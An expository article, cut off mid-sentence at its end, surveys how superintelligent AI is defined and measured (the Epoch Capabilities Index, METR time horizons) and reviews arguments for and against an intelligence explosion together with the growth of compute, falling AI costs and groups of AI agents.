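# The feasibility of superintelligent AI: routes, milestones and bottlenecks

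## What superintelligent AI means and how progress towards it is measured

Superintelligent AI, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is artificial intelligence that far exceeds people at virtually all intellectual work. No such system exists yet. Programs have surpassed people in single fields for years, such as AlphaGo at the board game Go and AlphaFold at predicting the shapes of proteins, but ASI would need a similar lead in nearly every field at once. Discussions of ASI usually start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI roughly as capable as a typical person at most intellectual tasks, and then turn to how much further AI could develop. Researchers disagree about whether and when anyone could build ASI, partly because they set very different thresholds for what counts as superintelligent.

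### How today's models are made

The leading AI systems grew out of large language models, which are neural networks, or mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes the current method as pretraining followed by further training, with extra computation when the model is used and software that lets it act.

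In pretraining, the model processes internet-scale text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. Factual knowledge and some ability to reason both improve these predictions, so the model acquires both.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, then a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best where a computer can do the scoring, for example by running code to see whether it passes its tests.

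A trained model also does better if it can compute for longer before it answers, for example by writing out a long chain of intermediate reasoning or by producing many answers and selecting one. The returns diminish, however. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that experiments tend to show logarithmic gains at best, which means that each tenfold increase in computing brings about the same improvement as the one before.

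Finally, developers turn models into agents. Software called a scaffold gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the result, and the model generates its next step from that result. Agents can run for long periods and in large numbers. Genewein and colleagues list results of recent AI runs, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow (the forced Navier–Stokes problem) and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

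### Two bars for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, since present models already are. Those models are not yet AGI because they lack generality.

Their bar for ASI is far higher. An ASI must reliably outperform a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it should be at least ten times faster. In this thought experiment, the experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Without that limit, no machine could ever pass, because people with unlimited tools and time could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and having it do the task.

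The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Much better" means that the gap between the ASI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If the median professional scored 100 on some test and the best human scored 130, an ASI would have to score 190. No such test exists for most intellectual work, so the rule is hard to apply exactly. The group also forecasts earlier milestones, such as an Automated Coder that can replace a company's whole programming staff.

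A system could pass the AI Futures test for superintelligence but fail DeepMind's. A model would pass the first test if it beat the best human by the required margin at every task one person can do. If each running copy did as much work as ten top experts, and the available chips could run a thousand copies, together they would do the work of 10,000 experts. An engineering project that would occupy 20,000 experts for ten years would take the copies twenty years, assuming the work divides evenly and the model finds no shortcut. The human group would finish in half the time, so the model would fail DeepMind's test.

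Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so whether a model meets their definition depends partly on how much hardware is available to run it. If a model fails a test because it needs twenty years to finish, twenty times as many chips would let it finish in one year and pass. The AI Futures definition depends much less on hardware. Two forecasters who agree about the technology may therefore give different dates for "superintelligence" because they define it differently.

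### Intelligence as a continuum

The DeepMind definitions have a precursor that measures intelligence without reference to people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also co-wrote the DeepMind study, proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In their model, an agent acts in an environment, observes the consequences and receives a numerical reward. The environment can be any that a program could simulate (a "computable" environment), such as a chessboard or a stock market. The agent's intelligence is its expected reward averaged over all computable environments. Because there are infinitely many of these, the average is weighted, and environments that a shorter program can describe count for more.

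The human level is an ordinary point on this scale. An agent that does better in some environments and no worse in the others gets a higher score, whether it started below people or above them. The scale ends at AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest score any agent can have. AIXI cannot run on a real computer because it weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. Programs can approximate it, and Genewein and colleagues note that the approximations improve with more computing power. They therefore treat intelligence as a continuum and see no need for an exact border between AGI and ASI. However, brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal step up the scale. Real systems may also improve unevenly, becoming far better than people at one task while remaining worse at another.

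The measure is nearly useless as a practical test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, conceded that it is computable only in the limit and that building a test from it "is not straightforward". The weighting is also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification but welcomes the link they draw between intelligence and good decisions in many environments. Genewein and colleagues themselves raise the simpler worry that an average over all possible worlds may be the wrong guide to usefulness in this one.

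### Effective compute

Nobody can calculate a Legg-Hutter score for a real model, so researchers rely on indirect measures. Some of these track what goes into a model. The basic input is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Another is algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches that level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled.

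Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A developer with four times the compute and methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute, equivalent to having twelve times as many chips with the old methods. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. But it is an input, and they consider it unsettled whether ten times as much brings one more step in ability or a tenfold gain. Answering that requires measuring what models can do.

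### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers usually measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Once the best models all score near 100 per cent, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, and most benchmarks reach that point within months or years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining Epoch AI's collection of 41 benchmarks into one scale.

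The method comes from educational testing. An examiner can compare two pupils who sat different exams, provided that enough other pupils sat both, because the overlap shows which exam was harder. In the same way Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, by fitting one formula to all the scores it has:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

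When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025.

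Only differences on this scale are meaningful. The calculation uses only models' scores, so no value of the index corresponds to a typical person's ability, let alone to ASI. It also assumes that one number can sum up a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, grant that this is false but defend it as a useful simplification. Their formula predicted most scores well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and several did worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse. Epoch AI adds that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite great skill in its own field, and that a developer can inflate a model's score by training it to do well on particular benchmarks.

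### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure of AI ability called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to complete tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate. AI agents then attempt each of the tasks, which number about 230 (METR, 2026), several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. It fits a curve to the results that shows the chance of success falling as the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at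 which that chance is 50 per cent. METR also calculates an 80 per cent horizon, which the original study found to be roughly five times shorter.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, though people often misread it as how long the AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. Success rates can also vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

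METR's time-horizon estimates for individual models are rough. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. In a note on the measure's limits, one of its main developers at METR (2026) insisted that the error bars are meant seriously. The growth rate is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would, however, shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

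However, equal proportional gains in time horizon do not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take people rises from two minutes to 30. Raising an AI's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Long horizons are also hard to measure because there are too few long tasks. According to METR (2026), an expansion of the task suite in January 2026 raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to only 31. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

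### Work that is hard to check

Both instruments have a larger gap in their coverage of tasks that a computer can't easily mark. A benchmark needs a score, and the tasks that are easiest to score are those a computer can mark. Reinforcement learning also works best on these tasks. A developer can turn nearly any automatically marked test into training material, so it is hard, as METR observes in its note, to write such a test without overstating how well models do in real work. When Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress, the three measures that showed one were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. The ECI and the time horizon rose together for years, but that agreement confirms less if both lean towards the same kind of task.

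METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of with an automatic check. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements to longer and more open-ended tasks, including designing new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

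*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal work. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the difference may come from the conversion, since Epoch AI vouches for the link between the ECI and the time horizon only up to the point where METR's older tasks became too easy. But a difference this large would be hard to attribute to the conversion alone.

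The gap matters more for ASI than for coding tools. Researchers who spend ten years on a problem have to decide which questions are worth asking, and may not learn for years whether they chose well. Some newer tests partly close this gap. In the Remote Labor Index, people grade AI's work on real freelance projects against a human's, and in another trial an AI agent owns and runs a café. Epoch AI expects more tests like these, perhaps as repeated case studies instead of benchmarks.

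## Whether a machine could exceed human intelligence

Nobody has built a superintelligent system, so the case that one is possible rests on arguments rather than tests. Most of these arguments go back to one that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought the first such machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he predicted that it would be built by 2000.

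A machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) addresses this gap in *The Singularity*. He argues that if people build a machine that is a better designer than they are, it can build a machine better than any that people could build. Since people built the first machine, the new one must be better than the first, and the same reasoning applies to each new machine. The argument doesn't establish how large each step is, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) allows for loops of this kind in which the gains soon fizzle out.

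### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as he or she is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

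It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Lacking the ability itself does not count as a defeater, because counting it would make the conclusion close to trivial.

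Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a physical machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. The physicist Roger Penrose objects that thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that an artificial system could exploit the same processes. If Penrose were right, the premise could therefore still hold, but today's chips could not match human intelligence. Chalmers admits that he can't rule out a nonphysical influence on the brain, though he sees little evidence for one.

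Whether the second premise holds depends on the method used to create AI. Machine learning is "extendible" because once developers have a human-level system, they can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Brain emulation, which runs a detailed copy of a brain as software, is not extendible on its own, because a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. An opponent could also claim that people are already at or near the upper limit of intelligence. Chalmers thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had only recently reached that limit.

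Most of the dispute is about the third premise. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who started the process. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the process. He still finds the thesis plausible, citing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer when an average person would have designed nothing important.

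IEET, a technology-ethics institute, published a complaint that Chalmers had presented this argument in a talk without defining AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's article defines them, but the definitions assume that mice, people and machines can all be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers therefore gives a second version of the argument that does not rely on a concept of intelligence. It requires only that machines can use some ability, such as programming, to build successors with more of it, and that this ability is linked to others that people care about. The link is uncertain, since programming skill might grow very rapidly while skill at making peace hardly improved. This is a realistic worry because today's models are strongest on tasks where a computer can check the answers.

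### Routes other than AI

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, compared five routes in his book *Superintelligence* (2014): AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He thought AI was the most likely to reach full superintelligence first, although he was unsure how long it would take. AI might need only a better program, whereas emulation has to wait for equipment that can scan a whole brain in fine detail. He considered drugs and genetic selection feasible but slow and limited. Brain implants carry surgical risks, and an external computer offers most of the same benefits. Better organisations would raise collective intelligence, but only gradually.

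Chalmers had likewise expected enhanced brains to be at best a first stage, because living tissue limits their speed. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, predicted instead that people would reach superintelligence by rewriting their own genes.

The biological routes remain far behind AI. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. Even a complete wiring diagram is well short of a working emulation. Some fertility companies rank embryos by genetic predictors of intelligence, but the expected gain is a few IQ points and each round takes a human generation. Brain implants let some paralysed people control a computer or speak through one, but they restore lost abilities and do not increase intelligence. Organisations are changing faster, mainly because AI agents now do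 some of their work.

### Room above the human level

A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, but software doesn't. According to Genewein and colleagues, digital minds have advantages that grow as computers improve.

Speed is the most obvious advantage a machine could have over a brain. Neurons fire a few hundred times a second at most, while a processor goes through billions of cycles. A machine may need far more operations for each thought, so it does not think millions of times faster, but better hardware will speed it up in a way that is not possible for a brain. Current models can process several books in seconds. They have memorised large parts of the internet, and developers can enlarge their working memory.

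Copying matters at least as much, because a trained model can be duplicated exactly, with everything it has learned, while a human expert takes over twenty years to raise and train. How much the copies add is disputed. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, assume that doubling the number of AI researchers roughly doubles the research they do. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that each human researcher brings new ideas and a different background, while the copies are identical. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies can retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker candidates. The reader agreed that a few copies would add output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns from many, because a company staffed by copies of one engineer would have all her blind spots. Both effects are real,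 and nobody has yet measured which is larger for AI researchers.

Copies can also share experience. A thousand instances can work on different problems and combine what they learn, for instance by averaging the changes that training makes to their parameters. People must pass on knowledge through speech and writing, which is much slower. However, Genewein and colleagues note that a record of what another agent did is not always enough to learn how to act. Finally, a digital mind can move to a faster or more economical computer, perhaps without stopping.

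Brains also have some advantages. Their analogue processing may use less energy. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argues that slow communication forces people to form compact abstractions, which machines may never need if they can exchange raw data. However, machines trained on human writing learn at least some of those abstractions. Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to plateau near human level, at least when many systems work together.

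### Physical and logical limits

Physics limits how fast signals can travel, how little energy it takes to erase information, and how much information a finite space with finite energy can hold, but Chalmers sees little reason to think that human thought is close to any of these limits. Time is a more immediate constraint. An experiment on a living organism or an economy can go only as fast as the organism or economy changes, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace it, and factories take time to build however good the plans are. Imprecise measurements also limit how well anyone can predict a system such as the weather.

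Some problems are too large for any computer. If each extra item doubles the work, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. These are often worst cases, however, and approximate methods can do well in practice. Logic sets stricter limits, since no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running. In a related result about self-improvement, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program makes it better. A machine could still test particular changes, as engineers do. People face all these limits too, so none of them is a reason to expect machine intelligence to stop at the human level.

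AIXI, the theoretical agent at the top of the Legg-Hutter scale, gives each computable hypothesis about its surroundings an initial weight of

2^(−length of the shortest program that describes it, in bits)

A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to describe than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of its weight. After every observation, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, so it explores when it expects the information to bring in more reward than exploring gives up. Although no agent has a higher average score across environments, a specialised one can do better in a particular environment.

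No computer can run AIXI, but AIXI considers only computable worlds, so the original version cannot represent itself as part of the world. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension addresses this problem. The mathematics proves that an ideal exists, but it doesn't show how close a real machine could come with reasonable resources.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that self-improving systems would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. That would take a long period of exponential or faster growth, and because such growth seldom lasts, he asks for unusually strong evidence. For example, a well-known 1960 model extrapolated population growth and predicted an infinite number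 of people by 2026, whereas forecasters now expect about 11 billion in 2100.

He also argues that ideas get harder to find, that energy and materials run short, and that one slow step can delay everything else. If AI made nine-tenths of the work instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only ten times faster.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in Elo, the rating system for players. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every 400 Elo points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so linear gains in Elo are exponential gains in odds. Chalmers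 had already warned that intelligence can grow explosively on one scale but not on another, so it is more useful to ask what a system can do.

Thorstad is more convincing about the positive arguments. Turing is a single example from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and cannot show that returns stay high over dozens of generations. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

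Bostrom's book has a more explicit model:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort, adjusted for quality, and recalcitrance is the effort that each further unit of intelligence takes. If optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the rate of improvement grows with the square of intelligence, which reaches infinity in finite time. Bostrom justified falling recalcitrance by supposing that capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. But much of that doubling was in hardware, which is not the same as intelligence, and Thorstad points out that the research effort behind it rose steeply.

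Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply by separating a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They find the weak one much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety, and they offer evidence from machine learning for the strong one. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns if AI improves itself faster than new ideas become harder to find. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk on the philosophers' criticisms, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but defends the prospect of rapid changes large enough to matter for safety.

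*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a simpler objection, that no system has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement in sixty years. That record is a good reason not to be confident. But Good's argument starts from a machine that can design machines better than people can, and for nearly all of those sixty years no machine could do much AI research.

### Possible, reachable and quick

Thorstad's critique does not challenge the possibility of superintelligence, and he says he is not arguing that it is physically impossible. The possibility has good support, since brains are physical systems, they evolved under tight constraints, and the known limits on computing give no sign of a ceiling near the brain's level. It is less certain how far machines could surpass people, and DeepMind's definition of ASI requires a larger margin than the AI Futures Project's does.

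There is less evidence that present methods can produce such a machine. Genewein and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict enough varied data roughly approximates AIXI's method of prediction, and that adding planning would bring it closer to the full AIXI agent. They therefore see no fundamental theoretical barrier between current methods and superintelligence, but they call the argument incomplete and mention weaknesses in planning and continual learning. In 2010, Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. AI's recent mathematical proofs suggest that he was too pessimistic about the algorithms, though they don't show that the same methods will work in every field.

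How fast machine intelligence would grow is a separate question. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take 20 years. In Bostrom's model, the same increase takes just under 18 months.

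## Getting there by more computing power and larger groups of AI agents

Genewein and colleagues start from an AI of roughly human ability and ask how it might come to surpass whole organisations of people. They describe four routes:

- scaling, which means more computing power, larger models and more data
- new methods that change or replace today's way of building AI
- groups of AI agents that can do together what no single agent can
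- recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

Developers can follow all four at once, and progress on one may help the others. More chips, for example, allow both larger models and more agents.

The same study lists seven possible bottlenecks. Developers may run out of good training data, and the demand for money, chips and energy may outgrow the supply. Neural networks may not be enough. Research may get harder as scientists use up the easy discoveries. Models that learn from human concepts may be unable to form new ones, and people may not find a reliable way to evaluate systems more capable than themselves. Accidents or a public backlash may lead to a deliberate slowdown. Genewein and colleagues suggest remedies for each bottleneck but leave open how serious any of the bottlenecks will be.

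Scaling and groups of agents depend least on discoveries that nobody has made yet, since developers already use both.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its developers use more compute, data or parameters. The error measures how badly the model predicts the next fragment of text. It roughly follows a power law:

error ∝ compute^(−b)

Under this formula, every tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by the same percentage. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute reduces it by 11 per cent and a hundred times by 21 per cent. Developers get the full benefit only if they enlarge the model and its training data together. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, beat larger models trained on too little data. Scaling laws have predicted results well over limited ranges, though Genewein and colleagues cite cases in which simple scaling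 laws fail.

Developers can also use more computing power when a model is run, either on one long sequence of reasoning or on many parallel attempts. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compared the two approaches on competitive programming problems. With a budget of 160,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), one long sequence scored about 0.49 and parallel attempts about 0.45, though parallel attempts finish sooner because they run at the same time. Lengthening the sequence eventually stopped helping, and only a combination of the two approaches, with up to 7.6 million tokens, raised the score much further.

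Better models need less of this extra computing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. The cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. Long reasoning is also costly with very large models because each token costs more, so Genewein and colleagues think model sizes may grow more slowly than compute.

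### The growth of effective compute

The DeepMind estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year multiplies three factors. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms make each unit of compute go three times as far:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this rate down to tenfold a year. Ten years of such growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. For every AI instance that can run today, there would then be enough compute to run more instances than there are people in the world. Each factor in the estimate is uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty.

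Hardware and investment together account for growth of 3.75 times a year, and newer measurements are close to that. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. It found that OpenAI's computing power grew faster, at around four times a year in 2024 and 2025. It also estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval: four to six). Leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the world total only by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which cannot continue indefinitely.

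The separate factors are harder to estimate. In a study of more than 500 AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware costs doubled. That implies that computing per dollar grew only 1.25-fold a year, less than DeepMind's figure of 1.5. The investment figure depends on whose spending is counted. The largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, or grown about 1.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). AI developers' spending on compute has grown much faster, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

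Genewein and colleagues chose a cautious figure for algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues had estimated gains of about sixfold a year. That rate, combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, would increase the effective compute of the largest models 30-fold a year.

Counting arithmetic operations also understates how quickly the capacity to run agents is growing. A chip that runs a model spends much of its time moving data, so its speed also depends on its memory and its links to other chips. Epoch AI took these into account and found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold.

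If investment stopped growing, companies would still buy chips every year, but only the other two factors would increase. Together, they would give 4.5-fold growth per year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to "at least" fourfold. Fourfold growth every year for ten years multiplies the total by about a million, which is one ten-thousandth of the increase in the full estimate.

### The falling cost of AI

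Fourfold annual growth without extra spending also cuts the cost of a fixed piece of work to a quarter each year. A job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $244,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. Genewein and colleagues call the result "cognitive industrialization", because many people could then afford work that only a few companies can pay for now. This shift would happen even if the best models stopped improving.

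Some prices are falling much faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The price fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

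The price of a given level of performance does not keep falling that fast. It falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches that level, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. The slower rate, which is close to DeepMind's figure, is the better guide for the billion-dollar job because that job stays the same for ten years.

Indices that cover the wider market show smaller falls. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, joined 21,024 list prices to a capability scale and estimated that the price per token at constant quality fell about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives more weight to models that people use more, and finds a fall of about 70 per cent a year. If each rate continued, the cost of the billion-dollar job would be:

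| Yearly fall | What fell | After 2 years | After 6 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | List prices at constant quality (Zhu) | $360 million | $47 million | $6 million |
| 70% | List prices weighted by use (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*) | $90 million | $730,000 | $5,900 |
| 75% (4-fold) | Cost of computing (Genewein and colleagues) | $63 million | $244,000 | $950 |
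| 92% (13-fold) | Cheapest way to reach a score (Roodman and Bye) | $5.9 million | $207 | Under 1 cent |

Much of the gap arises because the studies track different models. Roodman and Bye switch to a cheaper model as soon as one reaches the score, whereas Zhu's index includes all the models on sale, many of which are poor value. Zhu found no fall in prices between January and July 2026, and no clear fall in the price of a completed task. But the task data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest prices, too few to test the 13-fold figure. Prices may also fall for reasons other than better technology. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, which lets the companies charge less.

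Meanwhile, frontier models are getting more expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Cheap access to last year's best model is of little use to anyone who needs the strongest one available, for instance to defend a network against attackers who have it.

### New abilities or diminishing gains

More compute predictably lowers a model's error, but researchers disagree about whether ten times as much effective compute adds one more step in ability or multiplies ability by ten.

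Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls scaling compute "the key to AI progress". One argument for this view, known as the bitter lesson, is that intelligence is largely search, and a faster computer can search more. Genewein and colleagues object that brute-force search fails on nearly every realistic problem. Even in chess, programs improved by learning which moves to ignore.

Some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, which would make them hard to predict from a smooth scaling law. This may be partly due to how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. As its reliability on each step rises from 80 to 90 to 98 per cent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11 to 35 to 82 per cent. The model improves gradually at each step, but for someone who needs the whole task done, it goes from nearly useless to fairly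 dependable.

The Epoch Capabilities Index can support arguments for or against diminishing returns. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Steady gains from exponentially growing inputs look like diminishing returns. However, under the index's formula, a 14-point gain means about three times as many right answers for each wrong one on WeirdML, and about 17 times as many on ARC-AGI. The training method matters as well as the amount of computing, since models without the newer training in long reasoning gained only 6 points a year.

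Even the highest-scoring AI models are not yet adequate substitutes for staff. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

Genewein and colleagues make an argument for scaling that doesn't require settling the dispute. Even if individual models stopped at human level, millions or billions of them could run at many times human speed with enough compute, and together they might amount to a superintelligence. The argument depends on whether so many agents can work together.

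### How a group divides its work

There may soon be enough computing power for very large groups of AI agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents, assuming they run on cheap models.

In a typical group, one agent splits a project into parts, gives each part to a worker and combines the results. Each worker needs to keep only its own part in working memory, so the group can take on a project too large for one agent. Agents also communicate faster than people. Companies need layers of managers partly because one person can talk to only a few others, whereas an AI chief executive could exchange messages with every worker. Genewein and colleagues also consider a looser arrangement, in which agents trade services and market prices determine which work they do.

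Specialisation among agents is less advanced. The "specialists" in today's groups are often the same model with different instructions, so most of the benefit of a group comes from its agents working in parallel.

Parallel work has costs of its own. *SquidAgent* (2026), which describes a system for deciding when to split a job, compares the total time of the subtasks with:

time of the slowest worker + re-exploration + alignment

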